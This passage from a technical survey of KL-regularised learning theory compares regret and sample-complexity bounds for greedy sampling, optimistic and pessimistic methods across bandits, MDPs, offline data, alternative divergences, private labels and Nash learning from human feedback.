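The regret is therefore of order e^(2/β)·log T·log(MT)/β. The analysis of KL-UCB uses the eluder dimension to bound how often a new response can reveal a large error in the estimate. Here the bound doesn't involve the eluder dimension, because every earlier round had some chance, if small, of testing the estimate on any response that the current policy could produce. In the example with one good response in a million, the bound at β = 1 now depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm.

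### When each method has the better guarantee

Greedy sampling has a smaller bound than KL-UCB when e^(2/β)·log T is less than d. Over a million rounds, this requires d to exceed about 100 at β = 1, about 750 at β = 0.5, and about 6.7 billion at β = 0.1. Greedy sampling therefore has the better guarantee when the penalty is strong and the reward class is rich. As the penalty weakens, e^(2/β) grows so quickly that KL-UCB soon has the smaller bound. For very weak penalties, *When Greedy Sampling Explores* proves another bound for KL-UCB, of order √(d·T·log(MT)), which doesn't depend on β.

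For K separate actions, the guarantee for greedy sampling is never better than the one for KL-UCB. A class that covers all possible reward functions for K actions has log M of about K·log T, so the greedy bound becomes e^(2/β)·K·log²T/β. This is e^(2/β) times the bound that Ji and colleagues proved for KL-UCB.

These comparisons use upper bounds, so the true regret of greedy sampling could be much lower. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. The earlier example of an unlucky start suggests that some exponential growth is unavoidable. In that example, the better of two actions has a 40% chance of giving no reward on its first try. At β = 0.03, a greedy learner then waits about 17 million rounds on average before trying that action again. Over a million rounds, its regret would typically be about 0.1 per round, or 100,000 in total, whereas √(KT) is about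 1,400. The waiting time in this example grows as e^(0.5/β), so the exponent of 2/β in the bound may still be too large.

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* also compares the methods in a simulation with three prompts, three actions and five candidate reward functions. Each method ran for 5,000 rounds, with ten random seeds at each of ten values of β from 2 down to 0.0005. Greedy sampling had substantially lower regret when the penalty was strong or moderate. When the penalty was weak, it sometimes kept choosing poor actions, and KL-UCB had lower regret. This pattern matches the theory, but a problem with nine prompt–action pairs cannot test the claim about rich reward classes.

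### What comparisons add to the cost

When the feedback is a comparison instead of a numerical reward, the greedy algorithm of Wu and colleagues draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference. It fits the reward function that makes the observed choices most likely under the Bradley–Terry model, then uses the Gibbs policy of that function as the next policy.

Because the Gibbs policy depends only on reward differences, the proof needs only the errors in the reward difference between a response from the learned policy and one from the reference. These are the pairs the algorithm collects. Wu and colleagues state their regret bound with a factor of e^(1/β), but their full derivation gives 4e·e^(2/β)·d·log(MT/p)/β, where d is now the eluder dimension for reward differences. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* replaces d with log T here too, so the regret is of the same order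 as with direct rewards.

Comparisons thus raise the constant but don't change the growth in T. In the second step of the greedy proof, the constant rises from 72 to 24e², or about 177. A direct calculation better shows how much more data comparisons need. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, it takes about eight comparisons of two nearly equal responses to estimate their reward gap as accurately as one rating of each.

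Learning from comparisons takes more data when preferences are strong. The bounds assume rewards between 0 and 1, so under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer one response to another at most 73% of the time. Rescaling the rewards does not avoid the problem, because the model fixes their units. To allow a preference of 99%, the rewards must span a range of about 4.6. When two responses differ by that much, matching one pair of ratings takes about 200 comparisons, because nearly all the answers are the same. The exponential factor for greedy sampling also rises from e^(2/β) to about e^(9.2/β).

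The regret counts only the first response in each pair, so the bounds also leave out the loss from the second, which comes from the reference policy. In the earlier three-answer example at β = 0.1, the reference policy falls 0.37 short of the optimum. If the second response counted too, this shortfall would recur in every round and the regret would grow in proportion to T. Leaving out the second response is reasonable when paid annotators read both, but less so when the learner is experimenting on its users.

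The optimistic method in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* deliberately explores only with the second response, which does not count towards the regret. It draws the first response from the greedy policy, without a bonus, then chooses as the second the response whose comparison with the first is most uncertain. The regret bound is of order d/β up to logarithms, with no exponential factor, or √(dT) if that is smaller. For a language model, finding the most uncertain response among all possible texts would be as hard as computing the bonus.

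Wu and colleagues compared greedy sampling with optimism at β = 1, using six actions, random five-dimensional prompts and a linear reward. The optimistic learners added a bonus, with a multiplier of 0.3 or 0.5, to the estimates used to generate the first response. Over five runs, regret grew at a similar rate for all the learners, but greedy sampling ended with slightly more regret. The greedy learner also converged at β = ½ and β = ⅓.

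At similar penalties, greedy sampling did clearly better in the simulation in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*. The two simulations use different kinds of feedback, but the size of the bonus more likely explains the different results. The theoretical multiplier for the later simulation is about 15, at least thirty times the multipliers that Wu and colleagues chose by hand. A bonus that large protects against very unlikely errors and makes the learner explore much more than it usually needs to. With a small bonus, optimism did slightly better even under a strong penalty, but the guarantees for KL-UCB don't cover a bonus that small.

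## Decisions over many steps: how data needs grow with the horizon

In a Markov decision process (MDP), a mistake at one step can reduce the rewards at later steps. The fast rate still holds, but the amount of data needed also depends on the horizon H, the number of steps over which rewards add up. Unless stated otherwise, the bounds below are for the penalised objective and assume a reward between 0 and 1 at each step.

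### Soft values

To choose well at one step, a learner needs to know what the next state is worth. The soft value V*(s) is the highest penalised total that any policy can achieve from state s onwards. Q*(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in s, plus the average soft value of the state s′ that follows:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V*(s′)],

V*(s) = β · log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q*(s, a)/β).

The second line is the one-step maximum, β·log Z, with Q* in place of the reward. The optimal policy in s is likewise the Gibbs policy of Q*. Anyone who knows the rewards and transitions can compute all these values by working backwards from the last step. In problems with no fixed end, a discount factor γ multiplies V*(s′), and H stands for 1/(1 − γ), the effective number of steps.

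We can split the three-answer example into two steps. The model first decides whether to give answer A, and if not, it chooses between B and C. Under the reference policy, the average reward after rejecting A is 0.67, and the best possible reward is 1. The soft value lies between the two, at 0.69 for β = 0.5 and 0.83 for β = 0.1. At β = 0.5, the Gibbs policy for the first step rejects A with probability 0.53, which equals the combined probability of B and C when the model chose among all three at once.

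### The loss along a trajectory

The one-step identity, in which a policy loses β times its KL divergence from the optimum, extends to many steps:

V*(s) − V^π(s) = β · E_π[ Σ_t KL(π(·|s_t)‖π*(·|s_t)) ].

With discounting, each term also has a weight of γ^t. To see why the losses add up this way, suppose that π makes one choice and then the optimal policy takes over. By the one-step identity, with Q* as the reward, the loss is β times the divergence at that state. Each further choice π makes adds the same kind of loss at the next state. The average is over π's own trajectories, so a divergence in a state that π rarely reaches adds little to the loss. Liu notes that the sum is also the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over whole trajectories. At β = 0.1, a policy with a divergence of 0.01 at each of 50 steps has a total loss of 0.05.

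### Why adding up worst cases overstates the loss

Suppose the learner estimates Q* with an error of at most e everywhere and plays the Gibbs policy of its estimate. The loss is then at most e²/(2β) per step, or H·e²/(2β) over H steps. If the learner observes N transitions from every state-action pair, the largest error in its estimate of Q* is about √(H³/N). Substituting this for e gives a loss of order H⁴/(βN).

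This bound is too high by a factor of H because it assumes that the worst case can occur at every step, even though errors at successive steps are linked. The error in a Q-value combines the error in the next transition with the errors in the values of the states that follow, so overestimating one late state raises the Q-values of all the earlier actions that lead there. If every action in an earlier state leads there equally often, their Q-values all rise by the same amount, and the Gibbs policy does not change.

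Liu uses this link to get a better bound by adding up the errors in the estimated transitions along a random trajectory of the learned policy. The total varies between trajectories, partly because the policy picks its actions at random. The variations due to the action choices at different steps are uncorrelated, so their variances sum to at most about the mean square of the total, which is of order H³/N. The variance from each step is the variance of the Q-error across actions, which determines the loss at that step. The worst-case argument allowed a variance of order H³/N at every step, but here that bounds the sum over all steps, so the loss is of order H³/(βN).

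### Exploring an unknown MDP

The first fast rates for exploration came from proofs that add up worst-case errors. In pure exploration, where the entropy term has a weight of 1, Tiapkin and colleagues bounded the loss by half the sum, over the steps, of the largest squared Q-error at each state. Their method first learns a policy for reaching each state at each step. It then collects fresh trajectories with a mixture of these policies, uses them to estimate the transitions, and solves the estimated problem. The version for the penalised objective has similar stages and needs about H⁸S⁴A/(βε) trajectories, for S states and A actions. In pure exploration, the first stage needs about H²S times as many trajectories as the second, or a thousand times as many for ten states and ten steps.

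The algorithm in the same group's follow-up, *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023), needs only about H⁵S²A/(βε) trajectories. It replaces the separate first stage with an optimistic policy, which it follows except at no more than one randomly chosen step per trajectory, where it takes the action whose Q-value is most uncertain. The paper also proves the first fast rate for exploration in linear MDPs, which use d known features in place of a list of states. The bound there is H⁵d²/(βε).

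The follow-up uses the fast rate to learn a policy with a high unpenalised reward. The learner first imitates an expert from N demonstrations and uses the result as the reference policy. More demonstrations bring the reference closer to the expert, so the learner can use a stronger penalty without harm and explore with less data. To come within ε of the best unpenalised reward, it needs about H⁶S³A²/(N·ε²) trajectories, provided that the expert is within ε/2 of the best. The rate in ε is still slow, but doubling the number of demonstrations halves the bound. However, about H³SA/ε² trajectories are enough without demonstrations, so the demonstrations improve the guarantee only when N exceeds H³S²A, which is 200,000 for ten states, two actions and ten steps.

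Both papers bound sample complexity, not regret. Zhao and colleagues proved the first logarithmic regret bound for MDPs in 2025. Their algorithm, KL-LSVI-UCB, extends the optimism of KL-UCB to many steps. (LSVI stands for "least-squares value iteration".) Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step:

1. Fit a function to past data that predicts the reward at this step plus the soft value of the next state.
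2. Add a bonus where the past data leave the prediction uncertain, which gives a raised Q-value.
3. Convert the raised Q-values into soft values, then repeat for the step before.

The learner then plays the episode with the Gibbs policies of the raised Q-values. The proof requires the function class to contain Q* and the backward step to map every function in the class to a function in the class.

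The proof compares policies that follow the learned policy for the first h steps and the optimal policy afterwards. Increasing h by one changes the policy at a single step, so the extra loss is a bandit loss, at most 1/β times the squared error in the raised Q-value. That error is the sum of the fitting errors at the remaining steps. Zhao and colleagues bound the square of this sum by H times the sum of the squares, and adding up over the H steps gives a second factor of H. The regret over T episodes is of order H²·d·log(MTH)/β, where d is the sum of the eluder dimensions for each step and M measures the number of candidate functions and bonuses.

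This bound grows faster with H than the factor H² suggests. The dimension d is a sum over H steps, and the analysis scales rewards so that the total over a trajectory is at most 1. Allowing a reward of up to 1 at each step, with β on the same scale, multiplies the bound by another H². For an MDP with S states and A actions, the result is about H⁵S²A²/β, up to logarithms, with the same power of H as the bound in *Demonstration-Regularized RL*. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they obtain their logarithmic rate by accepting extra dependence on H.

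### Matching bounds with a simulator

In November 2026, Liu found how the data requirement grows with H for a learner that can sample any state-action pair at will. The learner knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities. It draws the same number of next states for every pair, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and solves the resulting MDP exactly. This takes about

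SA·H³ / (ε · max{ε, β})

samples in total, up to logarithms, plus a smaller term of order SA·H. SA counts the state-action pairs. Liu also proves that no algorithm can do better by more than constant and logarithmic factors, even if it chooses each sample after seeing the earlier ones.

The lower bound applies when ε is below about min{H, H²/β}. If β is at most H, this covers every useful target, because the reference policy is already within H of the optimum. If β is larger than H, the amount of data needed is unsettled for ε between about H²/β and H³/β. When ε is above H³/(8β), the reference policy meets the target without any data.

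The best earlier fast bound, from Lan's work, was SA·H⁵/(βε), which is smaller than the slow bound SA·H³/ε² only when ε is below β/H². The table gives the number of samples per state-action pair for H = 100 and β = 1, without constants or logarithms.

| Target loss ε | Slow bound, H³/ε² | Earlier fast bound, H⁵/(βε) | Liu's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁶ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁶ |
| 0.1 | 10⁸ | 10¹¹ | 10⁷ |
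| 0.01 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 10⁸ |
| 0.0001 | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁰ |

With H = 100, a policy's total reward can be as high as 100, so a loss of 0.01 is one part in ten thousand. The earlier fast bound improved on the slow one only when the target loss was a hundred times smaller than 0.01. Liu's bound improves on the slow one as soon as ε falls below β, which takes about H³/β² samples per pair, compared with 1/β² for a one-step problem. A long horizon therefore considerably increases the number of samples needed before the fast rate applies, although the power of H is the same with or without the penalty.

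### Two loops behind one choice

Liu proves the lower bound using a problem with a single decision. Each of two actions leads to its own waiting state, which gives a reward of 1 per step. At each step, the process has a probability of about 1/H of moving to a state that gives no reward from then on. Otherwise it stays in the waiting state. One waiting state has a slightly lower exit probability than the other, and the learner has to work out which.

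A process that leaves with probability 1/H stays for H steps on average, so changing the exit probability by Δ changes the total reward by about H²Δ. After N observations of each waiting state, a learner cannot reliably detect a Δ much smaller than 1/√(HN). The two actions can therefore differ in value by about √(H³/N) without the learner knowing which is better. For H = 100 and N = 1,000,000, that difference is about 1. The two-action argument for bandits then gives a loss of order H³/(βN) or √(H³/N), whichever is smaller.

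Liu simulated this problem with β = 1 and horizons from 20 to 320, using enough samples to stay in the fast regime. At the hardest gap, the loss multiplied by βN grew as H^3.02, close to the predicted H³ and clearly slower than the H⁴ given by the worst-case argument.

The third power comes from repeated visits. A trajectory may pass through the same waiting state H times, and an error in that state's exit probability pushes the value in the same direction each time. To test this, Liu replaced each loop with a chain of distinct states with the same transition probabilities, so that no trajectory visits a state twice. Errors at different states are independent and partly cancel. The loss, computed from the exact formula for many samples, grew as H^2.06 for the chains and H^3.07 for the loops over the same horizons. The chains need fewer samples per pair but not fewer in total, because the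 number of states in a chain is proportional to H and each state needs its own samples.

Most problems are much easier than the two loops. For a randomly generated MDP with ten states, four actions, H = 20 and β = 0.5, the measured loss times the total number of samples was about 13, whereas SA·H³/β is 640,000. Liu also shows that drawing more samples at noisy transitions that the optimal policy keeps returning to can reduce the loss, by a factor of up to 2.6 in simulations. However, the ideal distribution of samples depends on the unknown MDP, so a learner would first have to estimate it.

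### Why exact inference can need exponentially more data

When transitions are random, the exact posterior, which conditions on success, overstates the chance of lucky transitions. Levine preferred the penalised objective for this reason, and Liu adds the statistical reason that the exact posterior can be far harder to learn. Exact conditioning replaces the average soft value of the next state, E[V(s′)], with β·log E[exp(V(s′)/β)], which gives rare good outcomes much more weight.

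Liu's example is a choice between a safe action and a gamble. The safe action pays ¼ per step, or about H/4 in total. The gamble pays 1 at every step with a small probability q, and otherwise pays nothing. Under exact conditioning, the gamble is worth about H + β·log q when q is not too small. If q = exp(−H/(2β)), this value is H/2, so the exact posterior favours the gamble. If q = 0, the gamble is worth nothing and the posterior favours the safe action. To tell the two cases apart, the learner has to see the gamble pay off, which takes about exp(H/(2β)) samples. This is about 9 million samples when H/β = 32, and doubling H/β squares the number required.

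Under the penalised objective, the gamble is worth only qH, which is close to zero whether or not the jackpot exists. The best policy is almost the same in both cases, so the learner does not need to find out which one holds. In Liu's simulations, with H/β up to 20, the error in the penalised policy's action probability was below 0.1 after eight samples per pair. The estimate of the exact posterior stayed far from the truth until the number of samples reached the order of exp(H/(2β)).

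### Text generation

When a language model writes a response, the state is the text so far and each action adds a token, so the transitions are known and deterministic. If the reward r comes only at the end, the soft value of an unfinished text is β·log E_ref[exp(r/β)], where the expectation is over the reference model's completions of that text.

Liu's H³ is therefore of little use for estimating how many labelled responses RLHF needs. It measures how much data is needed to learn unknown transitions when the rewards are known, whereas in text generation the transitions are known and the rewards must be learned. The token-level KL penalties also add up to the penalty for the whole response, so a response of 1,000 tokens with one final reward between 0 and 1 is still a single action in a contextual bandit. Its length matters only indirectly, because longer responses may need a richer class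 of reward functions. The horizon matters again when a model talks with a user or calls external tools, because the replies are random and the model does not know their distribution. H would then be the number of turns rather than the number of tokens.

### Horizon factors that may not be tight

The bounds for exploring an MDP have no matching lower bound that depends on β, unlike the bandit bounds of Ji and colleagues, so the factor H⁵ may not be necessary. Tiapkin and colleagues conjecture that about H²SA/(βε) trajectories are enough. That would be smaller than the bound in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* by a factor of H³S, which is 10,000 for ten states and ten steps.

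Liu's results make the conjecture plausible. In the setting of Tiapkin and colleagues, the transition probabilities can differ at every step, so there are SA·H combinations of state, action and step to learn, and a trajectory visits each at most once. At about H²/(βε) samples each, the total is SA·H³/(βε) transitions. Each trajectory supplies H transitions, which gives the conjectured SA·H²/(βε) trajectories. This calculation assumes that exploration needs no more samples than a simulator would, which nobody has proved.

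The gap is wider for a learner with a fixed dataset. The pessimistic method in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* has a bound that grows as H⁷/(βε), and again there is no lower bound that depends on β. Without pessimism, the bound grows as H⁸ and is also multiplied by exp(H(H+1)/β), which is about 10⁴⁸ for ten steps and β = 1.

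## Learning from a fixed dataset: which actions the data must cover

An online learner that overrates an action soon tries it and corrects the estimate, but an offline learner cannot correct the errors its dataset leaves. Each bound below is for the penalised objective, with reverse KL or whatever other penalty the result uses.

Suppose the reference policy chose between two actions 1,000 times. It took its usual action 998 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and a rare action twice. The rare action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, but by luck it gave 1 both times. Its estimated reward is therefore 1, so a learner without a KL penalty will always choose it. The penalty helps only if it is strong. With penalty strength β = 0.1, the Gibbs policy computed from these estimates takes the rare action 10% of the time, but with β = 0.05 it does so 86% of the time. The loss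 at β = 0.05 is 0.59, partly from lower reward and partly from the penalty for moving far from the reference.

A pessimistic learner subtracts a margin from each action's estimate, and the margin is larger for actions with fewer observations. In their offline paper, Ji and colleagues use a margin of √(4·log(2SA/p)/N) for an action seen N times, where S is the number of prompts, A is the number of actions and p is the failure probability. At p = 0.05, the margin is 0.13 for the usual action and 2.96 for the rare one, which lowers the rare action's estimate from 1 to about −2. The learner then almost never takes the rare action, and the loss is close to zero.

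If the rare action really gave 1 every time, the same caution would lose 0.10 at β = 0.05. Two ratings are too few to tell whether an action is good or was just lucky, so any guarantee has to assume something about what the data cover.

### Covering every policy or only the best one

When the reference policy collects the data, the simplest measure of how well they cover a policy π is the largest ratio π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) over all prompts and responses. All-policy coverage takes the largest such ratio over every policy the learner might consider, while single-policy coverage, written C below, considers only the optimal policy. In the example, the all-policy coefficient is 1/0.002, or 500. At β = 0.05, C is about 1 if the rare action is bad, because the optimal policy hardly uses it, and 428 if it is good. A guarantee based on C is therefore strong when the learner should avoid the rare action,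 but weak when the action is good and the dataset lacks the information needed to learn that.

With the KL penalty, the earlier ratio bound limits C to exp(1/β), but only if the reference policy collected the data. When β is 0.1 or less, this limit is too large to help, so good coverage again has to be assumed.

Probability ratios ignore what similar responses reveal about one another. For a class of M candidate reward functions, theorists therefore also use

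D²(x, a) = max over g, h of (g(x, a) − h(x, a))² / E_ref[(g − h)²],

which is small if any two candidates that agree on typical reference responses also agree on a. All-policy coverage is the largest value of D², and single-policy coverage is its average under the optimal policy. In the three-answer example, where no answer is informative about another, D² is 1 divided by the reference probability. Its largest value is 20, while its average under the optimal policy is 5.4 at β = 0.5 and 18.6 at β = 0.1.

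### What a second batch of data can do

In their 2024 paper, Zhao and colleagues study a learner that can collect data twice:

1. Draw responses from the reference policy, collect ratings, fit a reward function by least squares and compute its Gibbs policy.
2. Draw more responses from that Gibbs policy and collect ratings for them.
3. Refit the reward function to both batches and return the new Gibbs policy.

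The first batch needs about D²·log M/β² ratings to bring every reward error below β, where D² is the all-policy coverage value. The second batch then comes from a policy close enough to the optimum that about log M/(βε) ratings suffice, a number that doesn't depend on coverage.

The size of the first batch does not depend on ε, so poor coverage adds to the total number of ratings instead of multiplying it. For D² = 20, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the two batches need 2,000 and 10,000 ratings, leaving out constants and log M. A bound proportional to D²/(βε) would give 200,000. Collecting ratings in two batches is also much easier to organise than collecting new ones after every update to a language model.

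Zhao and colleagues prove that, for β below ¼ and small ε, any algorithm needs about log M·min{1/(βε), 1/ε²} ratings on some problems, so the second batch is as small as possible up to constants. The first may be larger than necessary, because it has to cover bad responses as well as good ones. Ji and colleagues point out in their work on regret that the first batch's coverage coefficient, D², can be arbitrarily large. For example, if the reference gives one useless answer a probability of one in a million, and no other answer is informative about it, D² is at least a million. With comparisons instead of ratings, both batches grow by a factor of e^B, where B is the range of the rewards.

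### One batch and a pessimistic estimate

Without the second batch, the 2024 analysis gives a bound of D²·log M/(βε), again assuming all-policy coverage. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) replaces the largest D² with its average under the optimal policy. Its algorithm, KL-PCB, fits the reward by least squares, subtracts a margin proportional to D(x, a)·√(log M/n), and returns the Gibbs policy for the reduced reward estimate.

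With a pessimistic estimate, the average squared error in the loss formula is highest under the optimal policy, so the data need to cover only that policy. The error is highest there because the estimate is least accurate for the actions it underrates most, and these actions lose probability as the policy moves from the optimal one towards the learned one. The proof uses the fact that a quantity that is never positive cannot be positively correlated with its own square.

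A matching lower bound shows that the dependence on coverage is unavoidable. For any C between 2 and exp(1/(4β)), some problems with single-policy coverage of at most C require about C·log M·min{1/(βε), 1/ε²} samples. A learner that collects data in two batches avoids the factor of C because it gathers most of its data with a better policy than the reference.

The upper and lower bounds still used different measures of coverage. For S prompts and A separate actions, the upper bound was proportional to S²A²C/(βε) and the lower bound to SC/(βε), which is a factor of 1,000 apart with ten prompts and ten actions. Ji and colleagues closed the gap in May 2026, up to logarithms. KL-PCB with the count-based margin needs about

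SA·C / (ε·max{ε, β})

samples, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. The earlier margin was too cautious here, because it had to hold for the whole function class at once.

Proving the lower bound for weak penalties required a new type of hard problem. With a uniform reference over 100 actions and C = 2, the optimal policy can give each action at most 2% probability, so it must spread over at least 50 actions. Under a weak penalty, those actions must be almost equally good. The usual proofs, which use problems with one hidden best action, give too small a bound when half the actions are nearly optimal. Ji and colleagues instead pair up problems that a learner would confuse and count the pairs.

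### Doing without the margin

For a general reward class, the margin is as hard to compute as the optimism bonus. The greedy method of Wu and colleagues does without it offline as well as online. If the data are comparisons and the reference wrote both responses in each pair, they prove that

(6/β)·exp(2/β + 1)·log(M/p)/ε

comparisons are enough. The factor in front of log(M/p)/ε is about 120 at β = 1, 1,800 at β = 0.5 and 8 × 10¹⁰ at β = 0.1. The fast rate in ε survives without pessimism, but only a strong penalty makes the bound useful.

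An example with many rare actions shows why the penalty has to be strong. Suppose the reference policy takes a reliable action with reward 0.5 half the time. Otherwise it picks at random among 10,000 poor actions, each of which gives 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 the rest of the time. After 10,000 ratings, about 640 of the poor actions will have appeared and given 1 every time. At β = 0.1, the greedy policy chooses one of these lucky actions 90% of the time and has a loss of 0.49, compared with 0.09 for the reference policy. This happens even though coverage is good, with C only 1.9. Subtracting the count-based margin reduces the loss to below 0.005. At β = 1, the greedy policy chooses the lucky actions only 6% of the time.

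Liu (2026) proves in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* that greedy learning can fail in this way at any dataset size n, provided that β is below about H/log n, where H is the horizon, and the number of rarely seen actions grows with n. This can happen even with a single decision. The failure can therefore persist until n reaches about exp(H/β), which suggests that the exponential factor in the greedy guarantee reflects a real weakness. The proof does not settle how greedy learning performs when the set of actions stays fixed.

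### Coverage over many steps

Liu also proves the first β-dependent lower bound for offline learning in MDPs. With SA state-action pairs and small ε, the dataset size must be at least about SA·C·H³/(ε·max{ε, β}), which is C times the bound for a learner with a simulator. C now compares how often the optimal policy and the dataset visit each pair. A pessimistic method with a margin based on the observed variance matches this rate when β is at least 1.4H. For smaller β, Liu proves a rate with H⁴ instead of H³, which improves to H³ once the dataset contains enough visits to every pair that matters. The earlier bound in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* grows as H⁷, though for a slightly different kind of MDP.

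The condition β ≥ 1.4H makes the penalty very strong. With deterministic transitions, the optimal policy gives each trajectory at most exp(H/β) times its reference probability, which is about 2 times at β = 1.4H. The exact match therefore holds where there is little to learn, because the optimal policy is already close to the reference.

Random transitions weaken the link between the penalty and coverage. An optimal policy may favour an action because it could lead to a good state, land in a worse one, and then favour another promising action. Each time this happens, the trajectory's probability ratio is multiplied by another factor, and the final reward does not limit the product. Liu proves that such trajectories are rare enough for a weaker link to hold. If an event has probability p under the optimal policy, its probability under the reference is at least p^(1 + c·H/β) times a factor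 that depends only on H/β, where c is a constant. For β ≥ 1.4H, this is enough to learn from reference data without any assumption about coverage, but the amount of data needed grows faster than 1/ε.

### Other penalties

Whether a learner needs coverage at all depends on the shape of the penalty. Many penalties are f-divergences, which have the form E_ref[f(w)], where w = π(a)/π_ref(a) and f is a convex function. Reverse KL uses f(w) = w·log w, forward KL uses −log w, and the chi-squared divergence uses (w − 1)²/2.

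The larger the second derivative f″(w), the less an error in an action's estimated reward changes the policy. A small error shifts the action's probability by an amount of order π_ref(a)/(β·f″(w)), and the loss weights the squared error by the same quantity. Relative to the reference, this weight is 1 for chi-squared, w for reverse KL and w² for forward KL. If a policy makes an action ten times as likely as the reference does, an error on that action counts 1, 10 or 100 times as much as it does in the dataset. The proven data requirements follow the same pattern.

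| Penalty | Weight on a squared error | Sufficient data for S prompts and A actions | Uses pessimism | Ratio w for answer C at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 1 | SA/(βε) | No | 2.3 |
| Reverse KL | w | SA·C/(βε) | Yes | 3.3 |
| Forward KL | w² | SA·C²/(βε) | Yes | 6.8 |

Zhao and colleagues prove the chi-squared result for every f whose second derivative stays above a positive constant. For any such f, the loss is at most a constant times the average squared error under the reference, which is the quantity least squares controls. In an experiment with handwritten digits, they compared a uniform reference with one that chose the digit 0 more than half the time. The two references gave clearly different losses under reverse KL until the dataset was large, but the difference disappeared with much less data under chi-squared.

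The chi-squared bound does not depend on coverage, but the chi-squared penalty needs a smaller β to move the policy as far from the reference. At β = 0.1, the chi-squared optimum gives answer C a probability of only 0.33, while the Gibbs policy gives it 0.91. Raising 0.33 to 0.91 requires lowering β to about 0.022, which makes 1/(βε) four and a half times as large. Moving far from the reference therefore still increases the bound, through β instead of the coverage coefficient. The chi-squared penalty's value against over-optimisation is a separate matter, because it concerns the unpenalised reward.

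Forward KL matters in practice because putting the k3 estimator in the loss, as GRPO does, in effect applies it. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* gives the first 1/ε bounds for this penalty. Neither of the older proofs works here. The strong-convexity argument would bring in the reference's smallest action probability, which amounts to all-policy coverage. The argument for reverse KL needs the average error to be highest under the optimal policy, and with forward KL this may be false even for a pessimistic estimate. The new proof compares the learned and optimal policies directly and bounds the loss by

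(2/β)·E_ref[w²·(r − r̂)²],

with w taken at the optimal policy and r̂ never above r.

The squared coverage factor may be an artefact of the proof. The matching lower bound, SA/(βε), uses a uniform reference and does not show how the requirement grows with C. Forward KL stays finite when a policy takes actions that the reference never takes. When β is below 1, the optimum may depend on such actions, and a fixed dataset contains no information about them unless they resemble actions it does include. The theorem therefore assumes that the reference gives every action some probability.

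### Private labels

Annotators may not want to reveal their true preferences, for example about medical or political answers. Under local differential privacy, each annotator randomises the label before sharing it. The privacy parameter ν (ε already denotes the target loss) limits how much the shared label reveals. Changing the true preference changes the probability of any report by a factor of at most e^ν. The standard method, randomised response, reports the true preference with probability e^ν/(e^ν + 1) and the opposite one otherwise.

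Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, build the known flip probability into the reward fit and then apply KL-PCB with a wider margin. The loss still falls as 1/n under single-policy coverage, but n private labels are worth only

n·((e^ν − 1)/(e^ν + 1))²

ordinary ones. At ν = 0.5, a true preference of 60% appears in the reports as 52.4%, so its distance from an even split shrinks about fourfold and detecting it takes about 17 times as many labels. The multiplier is 1.7 at ν = 2 and 400 at ν = 0.1. A lower bound of the same order, for ν up to about 1, shows that no method can avoid this cost. It also includes the slow regime, which lasts longer under privacy because the learner needs more labels to bring its reward errors below β.

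Wu and colleagues tested the method on a one-billion-parameter Llama model with 38,821 comparisons of assistant responses. The formula equates these to about 97 ordinary comparisons at ν = 0.1, 2,300 at ν = 0.5 and 22,500 at ν = 2. The win rates were 53.0%, 55.4% and 60.7%, compared with 53.8% for the model before preference training. With about 2,300 test examples, sampling error is around one percentage point, so only the result at ν = 2 is clearly an improvement. Ordinary DPO without privacy reached 70.4%, but DPO is a different algorithm and the experiment did not include a non-private run of the pessimistic method, so the gap does not show how much privacy lowered the win rate.

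## Alignment as a two-player game and why the single-agent proofs do not carry over

Every bound so far assumes that each response has a reward, but human comparisons may not fit any set of rewards. Suppose people prefer a brief answer to a detailed one, a detailed answer to a friendly one, and a friendly answer to a brief one, each with probability 0.8. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference of 0.8 means a reward gap of log 4, or about 1.39. The three gaps around the cycle would then add up to 4.16, but for any three rewards they must add up to zero.

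A reward model can still be fitted to these comparisons, but the rewards depend on how often each comparison appears in the data. With equal numbers of each comparison, all three answers get the same reward. If half the sampled answers are brief and a quarter are of each other kind, the friendly answer gets the highest reward because it beats the most common one. Once training has made friendly answers dominant, a reward model fitted to new samples gives detailed answers the highest reward, and so on around the cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. With enough data, its predictions don't depend on which policy generated the responses.

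It is unclear how often real preferences form cycles. A group can have cyclic preferences even if each member ranks the answers consistently, but a consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a three-answer cycle, so their probabilities cannot average more than 2/3. A cycle in which each preference has probability 0.8 therefore requires some people whose own choices are cyclic. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) trained a preference model and a reward model from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the same data. The preference model was right on 94.8% of reasoning comparisons and the reward model on 87.8%, with little difference on chat. This gap is not evidence of cycles, because reading two solutions side by side may just make errors easier to spot.

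### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues treat alignment as a game between two policies that answer the same prompts. Write P(π ≻ π′) for the probability that a person prefers a response from π to one from π′. The first player's payoff is

J(π, π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + β·KL(π′‖π_ref),

and the second player's is 1 − J. Each player pays a penalty for leaving the reference, and the opponent receives it, which keeps the sum of the payoffs constant.

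Against a fixed opponent, the player faces the familiar penalised objective, with an answer's win rate in place of its reward. The best response is therefore a Gibbs policy. A regularised Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other. In this game it is unique and both players use the same policy, which satisfies

π*(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp( P(a ≻ π*)/β ).

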